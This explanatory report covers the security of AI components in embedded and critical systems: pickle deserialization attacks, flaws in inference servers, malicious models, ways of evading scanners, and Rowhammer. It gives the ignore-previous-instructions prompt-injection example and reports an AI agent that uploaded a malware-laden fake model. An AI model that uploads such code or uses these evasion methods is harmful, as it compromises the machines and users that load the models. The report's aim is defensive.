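# Cybersecurity by design for AI systems in embedded and critical settings

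## The software, hardware and larger systems around an AI model

An AI model is a large set of numbers, learned from data, that turns an input such as an image or a sentence into an output such as a label, a forecast or more text. To run, the model needs other software to load the numbers into memory, supply the input and pass on the output. That software needs an operating system, a processor and usually a network. Engineers often build all of this into something larger, such as a car, a warehouse robot or the control room of a water plant. An AI component is a trained model and the code that feeds it inputs and uses its outputs, working as one part of a larger system.

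Cybersecurity means protecting computers, networks and data from people who want to steal from them, tamper with them or stop them working. In an AI component, the model is only one of the things to protect. An attacker who wants a wrong output can doctor the model's input, replace the model file, break into the computer that runs it, or change the output on its way to the machine that uses it. Cybersecurity by design means that the maker deals with these threats from the first design decisions and is responsible for the result, instead of leaving customers to patch and isolate a finished product.

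### From the camera to the machine

Suppose a bottling plant uses a camera and a model to find cracked bottles on a conveyor belt, and a mechanical arm pushes the cracked ones off. The camera's firmware (the software built into the device) compresses each image and sends it over the plant's network. A preprocessing program decompresses the image, crops it and scales it to the size of the training images. The image then goes to an inference server, software that loads a trained model and uses it to answer requests.

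Triton, an open-source inference server from the chipmaker NVIDIA, illustrates the next steps. According to NVIDIA's *Triton Architecture*, a request arrives over the network or through a direct call from another program, and goes to the scheduler for the requested model. The scheduler can combine several requests into a batch, which it passes to a "backend", the adapter for whichever framework runs that model. NVIDIA lists PyTorch, ONNX Runtime and vLLM among the choices. The framework breaks the model into elementary operations, mostly multiplications of large tables of numbers. A driver, the program through which an operating system controls a piece of hardware, sends those operations to the processor, which reads the model's numbers from memory and writes back a result. The plant's control program then receives a result such as a 0.97 probability that the bottle has a crack, compares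 it with a threshold, and moves the arm.

Few of these parts come from the same firm.

| Part | Usual supplier | What the rest of the system trusts it to do |
|---|---|---|
| Camera or other input device | Device manufacturer | Report the scene unaltered |
| Preprocessing code | Open-source libraries, plus the product maker's own code | Cope with malformed files and pass on a faithful version |
| Model file | The product maker, an AI developer or a public repository | Hold the right numbers and no hidden program |
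| Inference server | Chipmaker, cloud company or open-source project | Load only approved models and keep requests apart |
| Framework | Open-source project, often with a large company behind it | Compute exactly what the model specifies |
| Driver | Chipmaker | Control the hardware without exposing one program's memory to another |
| Processor and memory | Chip manufacturers | Execute instructions correctly and keep data unchanged |
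| Control program and machine | Machine builder or product maker | Refuse commands that would be dangerous to carry out |

Here, to "trust" a part of a system means to rely on it, whether or not it deserves that reliance. Shostack + Friends, a blog on threat modelling, refers to the older term "trusted computing base", the set of functions on which everything else in a system depends.

NVIDIA's *Secure Deployment Considerations* warns that some backends of its Triton inference server execute code from the model repository, the folder where the models are stored. Triton does not run this code in a sandbox (a sealed-off environment), so the code can use any files, passwords and network connections that the server process can reach. With those backends, anyone who can write to the folder may be able to run programs on the machine. Triton's default setting reduces this risk by loading models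 only at start-up, so a file added later has no effect until the server restarts.

In a car the same layers sit closer together. openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system from comma.ai, runs on a small device behind the windscreen. One program reads the cameras and another feeds the images to a neural network, which predicts the path the car should take. According to a guide from ai-hpc, the network uses the tinygrad framework and runs on a Snapdragon graphics chip. Planning and control programs turn the path into steering and speed commands, and a separate circuit board called the panda passes these to the car's internal network.

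### The basic terms of security

Security specialists classify harm as a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. Confidentiality is lost when someone reads information they have no right to see, integrity when someone alters data or a system's behaviour, and availability when a system does not work when people need it. At a bottling plant that uses an AI model to detect cracked bottles, an intruder who copies the model file breaches confidentiality, one who changes the file so that cracked bottles pass breaches integrity, and one who crashes the server breaches availability.

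A weakness is a type of mistake, and a vulnerability is that mistake in a real product. The American non-profit MITRE runs the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public list of weakness types. MITRE's *New to CWE* gives the example of hard-coded credentials (CWE-798), which are passwords or keys that a developer has written into a product's source code, where administrators cannot change them. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) define a vulnerability as an instance of one or more weaknesses in a product that an attacker can exploit, harming confidentiality, integrity or availability. Each publicly disclosed vulnerability can receive a number in the CVE catalogue, and *Vulnerabilities* (2022), a page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains that the number ties the flaw to specific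 versions of the code. An exploit is the technique or program that uses a vulnerability, though some teachers, as in Montana State University's *Threat Modeling*, use the word for the successful attack.

Under the CVE rules, the organisations that assign vulnerability numbers may not accept or refuse a case solely because the product uses AI. However, they should not assign numbers to flaws in products that were never publicly available, so flaws in an AI component that a water company built for itself will not appear in the catalogue. When many products share the same vulnerable code, they also share one CVE number. A carmaker therefore learns that its cars are affected only if it knows they contain the vulnerable library. This is a reason to keep a bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the software, models and data in a product.

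NIST's glossary defines an attack surface as the set of points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to get in, cause an effect or take data out. At the bottling plant, the attack surface includes the server's network port, the model folder and the camera's cable. It also includes the conveyor belt, because anyone who can place an object in front of the camera can put data into the system.

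A trust boundary is a line across which data or commands need checking because the two sides are not equally trusted. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* recommends marking these lines on a data flow diagram, a drawing of the main parts of a system and what passes between them. At the plant, one obvious boundary runs between the office network and the inference server. Designers can easily miss another, between the model's output and the arm, because the output comes from the plant's own software. It still needs checking because anyone who controls the model's input also has some control over its output.

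### Security and functional safety

Functional safety is the protection of people and property from physical harm when a system malfunctions. The International Electrotechnical Commission, which writes standards for electrical equipment, defines it in *functional safety* (2013) as the part of overall safety that depends on units operating correctly in response to their inputs. Omron's *What Is Functional Safety?* gives the standard example of a heat sensor that cuts the power before a motor overheats. Heat-resistant insulation protects against the same hazard but doesn't count as functional safety, because it does not have to respond to anything.

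Security engineers plan for an adversary, so they can't estimate risk the way safety engineers do for worn parts and honest mistakes. If a shutdown device fails to act one time in a thousand, two independent devices will both fail about one time in a million. But an attacker who has found a flaw in that type of device can disable both at once, so the one-in-a-million estimate doesn't apply to attacks.

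In 2017, attackers used malware called TRITON against a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. The malware is unrelated to NVIDIA's server of the same name, and the case did not involve AI. The plant had a safety instrumented system, a set of controllers that start a safe shutdown in an emergency. According to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022), the attackers moved through the plant's networks to the safety system and modified the controllers' firmware in memory. They had complete remote control of the system. Bugs in the malware saved the plant. Several controllers detected an anomaly, the plant automatically went into a safe state, and the investigation that followed uncovered the intruders. The controllers' manufacturer, Schneider Electric, released a corrected version in June 2018, but almost four years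 later the FBI warned that older versions were still in use.

openpilot's developers tried to keep safety functions out of reach of the AI component altogether. The panda board blocks control messages unless the driver has switched on cruise control, and pressing the brake always stops them, as comma.ai's post *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model* explains. The board also limits the commands themselves. In the current documentation, *Safety*, the steering limit works out at 0.9 seconds of maximum effort to move the car one metre sideways. An intruder who takes over the neural network still cannot order a sharper turn than the board allows, provided the board itself is intact.

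The post also states that none of openpilot's functional safety depends on the neural network or anything else running on the main device. That seems too strong, because the post's own first principle is that the driver must always be paying attention, and the camera-based software that checks this runs on the main device. An intruder on that device could silence the warnings and then steer the car, within the limits, while the driver looks at a phone.

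Security measures can also interfere with safety. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) states, "Any security measure that impairs safety is unacceptable." Locking an account after three wrong passwords makes sense for email, but on a control panel it could kill someone by preventing an operator from stopping a chemical reaction.

### Embedded systems and critical systems

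An embedded system is a computer built into a machine to do that machine's job. Its hardware is usually fixed at the factory, and its power and memory are limited. Owners, mechanics and thieves can often open the case, but the CVE rules generally do not treat physical attacks as vulnerabilities unless the product has, or claims to have, a defence against them.

Many embedded systems belong to operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor or control physical processes. NIST's examples include industrial controls, building automation and transport systems. Its OT guide puts the typical lifetime of OT components at 10 to 15 years, sometimes longer, compared with three to five years for office IT. Many older controllers lack encryption, error logs or even passwords, and may not have the memory to add them. An AI model that takes up most of a small device's memory and power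 leaves even less for such features. Updates need thorough testing, and operators often have to schedule the necessary outages days or weeks ahead.

A system is critical when its failure can injure people or cut off a service that many others depend on. According to the NIST guide, an outage of electricity or transport can have economic effects far beyond the damaged equipment. A car's braking computer is both embedded and critical. Many embedded systems, such as talking toys, are not critical, and software that balances an electricity grid is critical even if it runs in an ordinary data centre.

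### Inherited and added weaknesses

An inherited weakness is one in the software or hardware under an AI component that would exist even without the model. If the bottling plant's camera has a hard-coded password, an intruder who learns it can log in and substitute old footage, whether the footage goes to a model or a person.

Some weaknesses exist only because a system includes a learned model. The clearest example is prompt injection, in which text placed in a language model's input makes it follow an attacker's instructions. MITRE's *CWE-1427* attributes the weakness to programs that build prompts by mixing outside text with the developer's instructions, so that the model fails to tell them apart. In the entry's example, a program asks a chatbot to explain the difference between two CWE entries. If a user types an entry number followed by an order to ignore all previous instructions and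 write a pirate poem, the chatbot writes the poem. This program is easy to fix because it can reject anything that does not look like an entry number, but the same fix would not work for a program that summarises emails, because their text follows no such pattern.

Some prompt injection vulnerabilities have CVE numbers. GCVE's *CWE-1427* page lists CVE-2024-3303, which let an attacker use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue, a restricted discussion thread, from the software-development platform GitLab. The damage depends on what the model connects to. One of MITRE's observed cases is a library that used a language model to write database queries and draw charts, where an injected prompt could make it run arbitrary Python code.

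In *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, Lai and Spring of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) argue that the weaknesses AI systems inherit from conventional software deserve attention first. They reason that an attacker who feeds a model deceptive inputs wants to change its outputs, and can do the same by breaking into the underlying system with well-practised methods. In their view, AI-specific problems therefore matter mainly once the rest of the system is secure. The argument is persuasive for a server with known, unpatched flaws, but weaker for a machine that takes its input from the open world. Someone who alters a road sign to mislead a car's camera needs no access to the car's computers, so patching them does not help.

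### Secure by design and the 2023 guidelines

Lai and Spring write that, to be secure by design, a manufacturer has to treat its customers' security as a core business requirement from the first idea for a product to the end of its life. The product should also be safe to use out of the box, with little extra configuration or cost. CISA and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had already published general principles like these for software. They applied these principles to AI in the NCSC's *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, published on 27 November 2023 (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2023). Agencies from 18 countries put their names to the document, and Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the contributors.

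The guidelines follow the life of a system through four stages:

- Secure design covers working out who might attack and how, choosing a suitable model, and restricting the actions an AI component can trigger. It draws on older principles such as least privilege, which gives each part only the access its task needs.
- Secure development covers checking suppliers, keeping track of models, data and prompts, and documenting them.
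- Secure deployment covers protecting the infrastructure and the model, testing before release and preparing for incidents.
- Secure operation and maintenance covers monitoring inputs and behaviour, delivering updates safely and sharing what incidents have taught.

The most demanding part of the guidelines asks providers to take responsibility for security outcomes further down the supply chain, make the most secure option the default, and tell users about any risk they cannot remove. This is because users, including companies that build someone else's model into their own product, typically cannot see enough of a component to judge its risks. NVIDIA's guide for Triton instead assigns ultimate responsibility for security to the developer who builds and deploys the solution. NVIDIA has a fair reason, since it designed Triton to sit behind a gateway that handles access and encryption, and it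 cannot know what each customer will put there. But by default Triton accepts web requests and does not encrypt its gRPC connections, so a customer who skips the gateway and never reads the guide ends up with an exposed server.

The guidelines are advice, and legal duties came separately. Their test for critical risk is also loose. It includes physical damage, but also leaks of confidential information and "legal implications", which would cover almost any company's chatbot. The guidelines say that early investment "will prevent costly redesigns later" but give no figures. NIST gives a more modest and more believable reason for starting early, which is that an organisation without the time and money to secure a system before deployment is unlikely to find them afterwards.

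## Weaknesses inherited from software libraries, servers and model files

A trained model only does arithmetic, so conventional code does everything else, and developers seldom write that code themselves. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories*, found that the source code of 52 open-source large language models (LLMs) imports 482 different Python packages, of which 94 come with Python and 388 come from outside developers. Sixty per cent of the packages appeared in only one project, so besides a small core that nearly everyone uses, there are many others with far fewer users to notice mistakes.

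vLLM, a widely used open-source inference server, had a flaw that depended on this kind of borrowed code. Action1's *CVE-2026-22778* describes how an attacker could send vLLM a malformed image and learn addresses in the server's memory, which undermines a standard defence that places programs at unpredictable locations. The attacker could then exploit an overflow in the JPEG 2000 decoder that vLLM uses through two media libraries, OpenCV and FFmpeg, and run code on the server. Neither step involves the model. A photo-sharing site that passes strangers' pictures to the same decoder inherits the same overflow.

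### How loading data can run an attacker's program

A running program keeps its data as objects in memory. To save an object or send it elsewhere, the program turns it into a string of bytes (serialization), and the receiver rebuilds the object from those bytes (deserialization). A plain format such as JSON can represent only text, numbers, true-or-false values, and lists or groups of these, so an ordinary JSON parser does not run any of the data as code.

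Pickle, the format built into Python, can save almost any Python object because a pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the object (Kellas, Li et al., *PickleBall*, 2025). A small interpreter inside Python carries out the instructions in order and keeps its intermediate results on a stack, a pile where it adds and removes items at the top. One instruction looks up a Python function by name and puts it on the stack. Another takes a function and its arguments off the stack, calls the function, and puts the result back. Both have good uses in libraries, such as reading a model's weights (its learned numbers) from a second file while rebuilding an object.

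An attacker can use the same two instructions. The first fetches `os.system`, the Python function that passes a command to the operating system, and the second calls it with the attacker's command. The command runs while the file is loading, before the program that opened the file has an object to check, and it runs with all of that program's permissions. The rest of the file can hold a working model, so the user may notice nothing wrong afterwards.

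Security researchers have warned since 2011 that whoever supplies pickle data can choose what code the receiving machine runs. Pickle nevertheless became the usual way to save models in PyTorch, the most popular framework for developing them, and programmers also use it to send messages between parts of a server. Both uses expose the receiving machine to this weakness, which MITRE lists as CWE-502, deserialization of untrusted data.

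### What the public advisories record

GitHub, the main site for sharing open-source code, publishes security advisories that give the affected package, the severity and the type of weakness. Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, searched the advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 for keywords such as "llm", "openai", "langchain" and "vllm", and found 295 advisories about 133 packages. They then read each package's documentation and judged that 84 packages, with 226 advisories, exist to run or coordinate language models. Another 16, with 34 advisories, are general tools that often sit beside a language model, such as databases for document search. The other 33 had little to do with language models and had matched a keyword largely by chance.

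The ten commonest weaknesses across all 295 advisories were old ones. An advisory can list more than one.

| Weakness | What goes wrong | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Code injection (CWE-94) | The program runs outside text as code | 24 |
| Command injection (CWE-77) | Outside text becomes part of a command | 22 |
| Deserialization of untrusted data (CWE-502) | Rebuilding an object from outside data runs code | 22 |
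| Operating-system command injection (CWE-78) | Outside text becomes part of a command to the operating system | 19 |
| Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | Outside text runs as a script in another user's browser | 19 |
| Path traversal (CWE-22) | A crafted file name reaches files outside the permitted folder | 18 |
| Inefficient regular expressions (CWE-1333) | Crafted text makes a pattern search run for a very long time | 14 |
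| Missing resource limits (CWE-770) | One user can claim unlimited memory or connections | 12 |
| Uncontrolled resource consumption (CWE-400) | Requests exhaust the machine | 11 |
| SQL injection (CWE-89) | Outside text becomes part of a database query | 11 |

Shifat and colleagues conclude that the data contain no new class of implementation weakness specific to language models. This finding supports Lai and Spring's advice to deal with conventional flaws first, but the method favours such a result, because people who write advisories choose from a list of mostly coding mistakes and have usually found and fixed a coding mistake.

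The researchers partly corrected for this. They drew 100 advisories at random from the first two groups of packages, and two of them independently labelled each one using a second scheme, the top ten risks for language-model applications from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance. An advisory could get several labels, and 37 did. "Supply chain" applied to 44, "excessive agency" (a model with more freedom or access than it should have) to 20, and prompt injection to 18. Eight of the 20 excessive-agency cases were also labelled as command injection. In one kind of case, an attacker's text influenced the model's request to a tool, and the tool inserted the model's output into a command without checking it. The missing check is an ordinary bug, but the attacker reaches it through the model, and that route belongs with the added weaknesses.

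OWASP's supply-chain category covers compromised models, data, tools and dependencies, so a bug in almost any library that other people build on can qualify. The 44% figure therefore doesn't mean that attackers tampered with the supply chain in 44 cases.

The advisories also cover only flaws that somebody found and reported in open-source packages, so they omit flaws in a carmaker's private code and any that a vendor announces only on its own website. GitHub has no field for whether a flaw involves a language model, so the team had to search by keyword and missed packages whose advisories used none of the keywords. The counts depend on where security researchers choose to look, and they cannot be converted into failure rates because nobody knows how many packages of each kind researchers have examined with equal care. About a fifth of the advisories had no fix when the team collected the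 data.

### One unsafe pattern in six servers

In 2024, researchers at Oligo Security found that Llama Stack, Meta's toolkit for running its Llama models, let anyone who could reach one of its network connections run code on the server. The connection required no password, and Llama Stack read messages from it with `recv_pyobj`, a function in the Python version of the ZeroMQ messaging library. This function unpickles each message as it arrives, which can run code contained in the message.

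Oligo went on to find nearly identical code in five other inference servers, and named the pattern ShadowMQ.

| Server | CVE number | What happened when Oligo reported the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Stack (Meta) | CVE-2024-50050 | Meta replaced pickle with JSON |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | The project made a newer engine without the flaw the default |
| TensorRT-LLM (NVIDIA) | CVE-2025-23254 | NVIDIA added a check that the sender holds a secret key |
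| Max Server (Modular) | CVE-2025-60455 | Modular replaced pickle with msgpack, a data-only format |
| Sarathi-Serve (Microsoft, for research) | None | Microsoft did not patch it |
| SGLang | None at first | The maintainers made incomplete fixes |

Oligo documents copying between some of the products. The vulnerable file in SGLang begins with the words "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular borrowed from both vLLM and SGLang. The Hacker News, a security news site, traces all of the vulnerabilities to the flaw in Meta's code, but Oligo gives no similar evidence that vLLM or NVIDIA copied from Meta. Programmers at different companies could have chosen the same convenient function independently, especially as its documentation included little warning. The distinction matters little to a company choosing a server, because six products from different makers had the same flaw and switching between them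 might not have helped.

Some of the repairs are stronger than others. Meta and Modular replaced pickle with a different format, which removes the instructions that an attacker needs. NVIDIA's check blocks anyone without the key but leaves pickle in place, so an attacker who steals the key can still run code. Oligo lists vLLM's flaw as fixed, but The Hacker News notes that the old engine still has it. An operator who switches back to that engine, perhaps because an older model needs it, would be exposed to the flaw again.

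SGLang shows how hard it can be to remove an unsafe practice from a large codebase. In March 2026, CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the reporting of vulnerabilities, published two more cases of SGLang unpickling network messages from unidentified senders, one in the code for image generation and one in the code that splits work between machines. Version 0.5.10 fixed both. In July, CERT/CC's *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026) described the same mistake in another part of the program, with no patch and no reply from the maintainers. They had begun moving to msgpack, but the setting that allows pickle between processes was still on by default. Two weeks later, CERT/CC listed six further flaws, also without patches. One was in a "safe" unpickler that the maintainers had added as a defence,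 which relied on an incomplete list of forbidden functions.

Companies normally use package names and version numbers to identify the patches they need. A company that learns of a flaw in vLLM can check whether it uses vLLM, but that check misses a file copied from vLLM into another product. Each copy of the flaw has to be found, given a CVE number and fixed separately. SGLang's copy included a comment stating that the file came from vLLM, so a search for that comment when the vLLM flaw was disclosed would have found it.

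Oligo also reports thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the public internet. That count may include software with no link to AI, since plenty of it uses ZeroMQ, and Oligo says only that some of the connections clearly belonged to working inference servers. Oligo demonstrated attacks on TensorRT-LLM and Max Server but reported none by criminals.

Attackers have also exploited a flaw in LMDeploy, an open-source toolkit for serving language models, according to an April 2026 report in The Hacker News (2026). LMDeploy's image loader fetched pictures from any web address in a request, including addresses on the private network behind the server. An outside attacker could use the server to reach machines that were not exposed to the internet. In a factory, these might include older controllers that have no passwords.

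The second case is LiteLLM, a program that passes requests on to other AI services. It had a screen for testing a connection to an external tool before saving it. The code behind the screen accepted a complete server configuration, which let any user with a login run commands on the machine. In June 2026 CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, according to The Hacker News' *LiteLLM Flaw CVE-2026-42271 Exploited in the Wild, Chains to Unauthenticated RCE* (2026). Both cases are familiar mistakes in web software, and exploiting them didn't require pickle or manipulating the model.

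### How long flaws stay hidden in dependencies

Liu and colleagues matched the packages behind the 52 language models they studied to a commercial vulnerability database and found 890 known vulnerabilities. The median time from the first release containing a flaw to its public disclosure was 56.2 months, compared with 39 months in an earlier study of the wider Python ecosystem. Liu and colleagues suggest that the packages behind language models get less scrutiny.

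The comparison is weaker than it looks. TensorFlow (a machine-learning framework), Django (for building websites) and Ansible (for administering servers) account for 632 of the 890 vulnerabilities, so the median describes a few large, old packages more than AI software in general. The median and the 39-month figure also come from different sets of reports, and neither can include undiscovered flaws.

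Even a 39-month delay matters for industrial controllers, which often stay in service for a decade or more. If half the flaws in a controller's software are found only after three or four years, the owner will need patches long after delivery, however carefully the maker checked for known vulnerabilities when it shipped.

The team also looked at the files in which projects declare which package versions they accept. Of the 33 projects with such a file, 25 allowed at least one version with a known vulnerability. That figure probably overstates the danger, because an installer usually picks the newest version in the accepted range, and a project may never call the faulty function. Entries that demand one exact version are stronger evidence, because they leave the installer no choice, and about a fifth of them pointed to a vulnerable version. Makers of embedded systems have good reason to fix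 exact versions, since they can then test the exact combination they ship, but they have to revisit the choice each time a flaw is disclosed.

Only nine of the 52 projects had accepted a code change that dealt with a vulnerability. Half of the updates to a repaired version came within 11 days of its release, so updating need not take long.

### Malicious models

Few companies train a model from scratch. They download one, often from Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, and may then fine-tune it (train it a little further on their own examples). Anyone can upload a model to the site, which gained 1.4 million new models in 2025, according to JFrog's *2026 Software Supply Chain Security State of the Union* (2026).

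The number of malicious models depends heavily on what is counted. JFrog, which sells tools for checking software supplies, found 495 models with working attack code, such as code that steals passwords or opens a connection through which an attacker can control the machine. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, searched all 3.27 million public model repositories in November 2026 but checked only models in GGUF, a format often used to run language models on personal computers, and found five malicious ones. At the other extreme, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, started from 16,977 models that the security company Protect AI had flagged by January 2026.

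The largest number is the least alarming per flagged model, because a flag can mean that loading the file might run code, whether or not anyone put harmful code there. The flagged model that appeared most often in other people's software was one of Hugging Face's own test files. JFrog's figure of 495 is closer to a count of attacks. That is a tiny share of millions of models, but companies don't choose models at random, and attackers give their uploads attractive names.

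Flags also had little effect on use. Nguyen and colleagues searched GitHub for the names of the flagged models and found 3,757 of them, or 22.1%, in the code of 5,040 projects. One sentiment classifier appeared in 449 projects, including one that publishes ready-to-run software packages containing the reference. The team then looked for recurring patterns in the code around the model names in 817 projects and found none that checked where the model came from. The search could only detect common patterns, so it would miss an occasional project that did check. Some developers had also set an option called `trust_remote_code`, which lets a model's repository run its own Python programs on the user's machine.

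With that option on, the format of the weights no longer matters. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a case that JFrog discovered on 24 November 2026. An AI agent had uploaded a fake version of a small Llama model. Its configuration file directed the loading software to the attacker's Python files, which would run before the software read any weights. The agent tried the model on its own machine and published its own passwords. Five hours later the same account uploaded a second model with no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning. The site disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog saw no sign of a real victim.

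### Scanners and restricted loaders

Hugging Face and many companies run scanners that read a pickle file without loading it and look for suspicious function names. Scanners that use a list of forbidden functions miss any dangerous function left off the list, while those that use a list of permitted functions flag every harmless but unusual model. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, flagged 177 of 706 harmless models.

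They also describe two ways to hide an attack. An attacker can pack the pickle data into an archive that PyTorch can open but the scanner cannot. Or the file can alter Python's table of numeric codes for functions and then call a dangerous function by its code, so that the function's name never appears in the usual place. Their own scanner follows the file's instructions without executing the dangerous ones, and examines what each function is for. It caught all 92 malicious files in their test set and flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones. That is a large improvement, but the same team built the scanner and assembled the test set, and attackers have not had time to adapt.

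Many scans also end without a verdict. *Beyond F1* (Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues, 2026) tested three open-source scanners on artificial pickle and PyTorch files built for the study. Grouping near-identical copies left 70 malicious and 65 harmless cases. ModelScan reached a verdict in only 67 of the 135 cases. All 67 verdicts were correct, but 48 of the 68 unresolved cases were malicious. ModelAudit caught all 70 malicious cases but also flagged 60 of the 65 harmless ones. Fickling flagged every case it could handle, harmless or not. The harmless files deliberately contained unusual code, so false alarms would probably be rarer in ordinary use. Missing verdicts matter more for an automatic pipeline, because if it treats "no problem reported" as "safe", it will let through files that the scanner failed to analyse.

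A restricted loader refuses to call any function outside a short approved list. PyTorch has had one since 2022 and made it the default in version 2.6. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files and found that 15.4% contained a model this loader would reject. The makers of Flair, a text-analysis library, switched the restriction off so that their models would keep working, and anyone who uses Flair inherits that decision, probably without knowing it. The loader has also had a serious bug, CVE-2025-32434, which Liu and colleagues cite. In PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier, it allowed a malicious weights file to run code by a route that developers had thought safe.

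PickleBall, built by Kellas and colleagues, analyses each library's source code to create a separate approved list for it. In their tests, it blocked every malicious model and loaded 79.8% of the harmless ones. That may suit a research group that tries many models. A manufacturer that ships one model for ten years can avoid the problem by converting the model once, on an isolated machine, to a format that contains no instructions.

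### Data-only formats

Hugging Face introduced such a format, safetensors, in 2022. A safetensors file has a header that describes each table of numbers, followed by the numbers. The format has no place for a function call, and *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) credits the design with preventing code execution entirely. Software that reads these files can still have bugs, but an attacker would have to find one to exploit.

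Newer model repositories seem less likely to contain pickle files. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9% of repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. Qin and colleagues found them in 9.3% of similarly popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The difference does not measure a decline over time, because the first figure covers repositories of every age and the second only new ones. Old repositories remain in use, and their owners often keep the pickle file next to the safetensors copy, so a program that loads the pickle file is still at risk.

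Safetensors is safe because it holds little more than a model's weights. It doesn't describe how to connect them, so the code that builds the model must come from elsewhere. Little can go wrong if that code comes from a trustworthy library, but if it comes from the same unknown source as the weights, an attacker can put malware in it, as the agent with the fake Llama model did.

Formats that describe the whole model in plain data are harder to secure. A JSON file can contain the name of a function, and a loader that looks up the name and calls the function has the same problem as pickle. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, examined loaders advertised as restoring complete models safely. They found six previously unknown flaws, each of which let a model file run an attacker's code. Some were in the "safe mode" of Keras,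 a popular framework whose files consist mainly of JSON. Their survey of practitioners found that names like "safe mode" led people to trust the software more than was justified.

vLLM had a similar gap. The entry for NVD's *CVE-2026-41523* (2026), in the US government's vulnerability database, describes a security check in the code that loads a model's activation functions, the simple formulas between its layers. The developers had written the check as an `assert` statement, which Python skips when someone runs it in its optimised mode. On a server in that mode, a malicious model from Hugging Face could run any code it liked until version 0.22.0 fixed the fault.

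GGUF is also a data format, and the five models that Düzgün found show a cruder way around it. In the main campaign, the attacker attached a Windows remote-control program to the end of a GGUF file, where it does nothing by itself. Later the attacker changed the file's chat template, the text that the software wraps around each prompt, so that the model would print a command for unpacking the program. The attack works only if a person or a coding assistant runs that command. The report's title refers to more than 2,400 victims, but that is the number of downloads, and many of those who downloaded a file may never have run the command.

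### Signatures and bills of materials

A digital signature lets users detect tampering with a model. The publisher computes a short fingerprint of the model's files and signs it with a private key. The user recomputes the fingerprint and checks the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if anyone has changed even one number in the files since the publisher signed them. This protects users if someone breaks into the site that hosts the model. Stokel-Walker (2026) mentions in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that AI agents hacked one such site, Hugging Face, earlier in 2026.

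A valid signature proves that the holder of a certain key signed those exact files, but not that the files are harmless. The agent that published the fake Llama model could have signed it. The user therefore has to decide in advance whose key to accept and make the device refuse everything else. The signature should cover the configuration, the chat template and any accompanying code, because attackers have used all of these. A signature also cannot reveal poisoned training data, since an honest publisher may unknowingly sign a model with a hidden fault. Researchers have proposed signing models, but the code patterns that Nguyen and colleagues collected contain no evidence that developers check for signatures.

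A bill of materials helps most after delivery, when a maker needs to know which products contain a newly disclosed flaw. It should also record each AI model's fingerprint and the model it was derived from. Nguyen and colleagues found 419 models that others had fine-tuned from flagged ones. Of these, 24 came from the mood classifier, and only four of the 24 had moved to safetensors. A company that uses one of the other 20 under a new name has no reason to connect it with the warning on the original.

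The list shows only what people record in it. An entry for SGLang would not have revealed the file that came from vLLM unless someone had also recorded copied code. Many organisations may also overestimate how complete their records are. In a survey of 1,508 professionals that JFrog commissioned, 59% reported full knowledge of where their production software comes from, yet 48% needed a week or more to produce proof of compliance for an audit. JFrog sells products that would speed this up, but a week is a long time to wait to learn whether a machine contains a flaw that attackers are already using.

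## Weaknesses inherited from memory chips and processors

A signature check can show that a model file arrived unaltered, but it happens before the model runs. The weights then stay in the computer's working memory, sometimes for months, and the processor reads them again for every input. All the software described so far relies on the memory to return exactly what a program stored. Researchers have known for more than a decade that an attacker can sometimes change stored data without writing to it.

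### How Rowhammer works

Working memory, or DRAM, stores each bit as an electrical charge in a tiny capacitor. The capacitors leak, so the memory has to refresh them many times a second. They are arranged in rows, and the chip must activate a whole row to read any data in it. Each activation slightly disturbs the charge in neighbouring rows. Normally the next refresh restores the charge in time. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads certain rows so often that a nearby capacitor loses too much charge before the next refresh, and its bit flips. The flipped bit may belong to another program, whose memory the attacker has no permission to access.

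Memory makers responded with a defence called target row refresh. The chip keeps a short list of the rows that programs activate most often and refreshes their neighbours early. Because the list is short, attackers can evade the defence by also reading many decoy rows, which push the rows used in the attack off the list.

Only some memory cells flip, and Roy, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ROBBIN* that the pattern of faulty cells can be very different even between chips of the same type from the same manufacturer. An attacker therefore has to test the chip in the target machine, and cannot simply reuse a map made from another robot of the same model.

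### What one flipped bit does to a model

Many models store each weight as a 16-bit floating-point number, which works like scientific notation in base two. One bit holds the sign, five hold the exponent and ten hold the fraction. The processor finds the power of two by reading the exponent bits as an ordinary binary number and subtracting 15.

The weight 0.5 is 2⁻¹, so its exponent bits are 01110, which is 14. Flipping the top bit to 1 gives 11110, which is 30, and the weight becomes 2¹⁵, or 32,768. Flipping the last bit of the fraction instead would change 0.5 only to about 0.5005. Every weight between −2 and 2 has a 0 in the top exponent bit, and most trained weights are well inside that range, so a single flip could make nearly any of them far larger.

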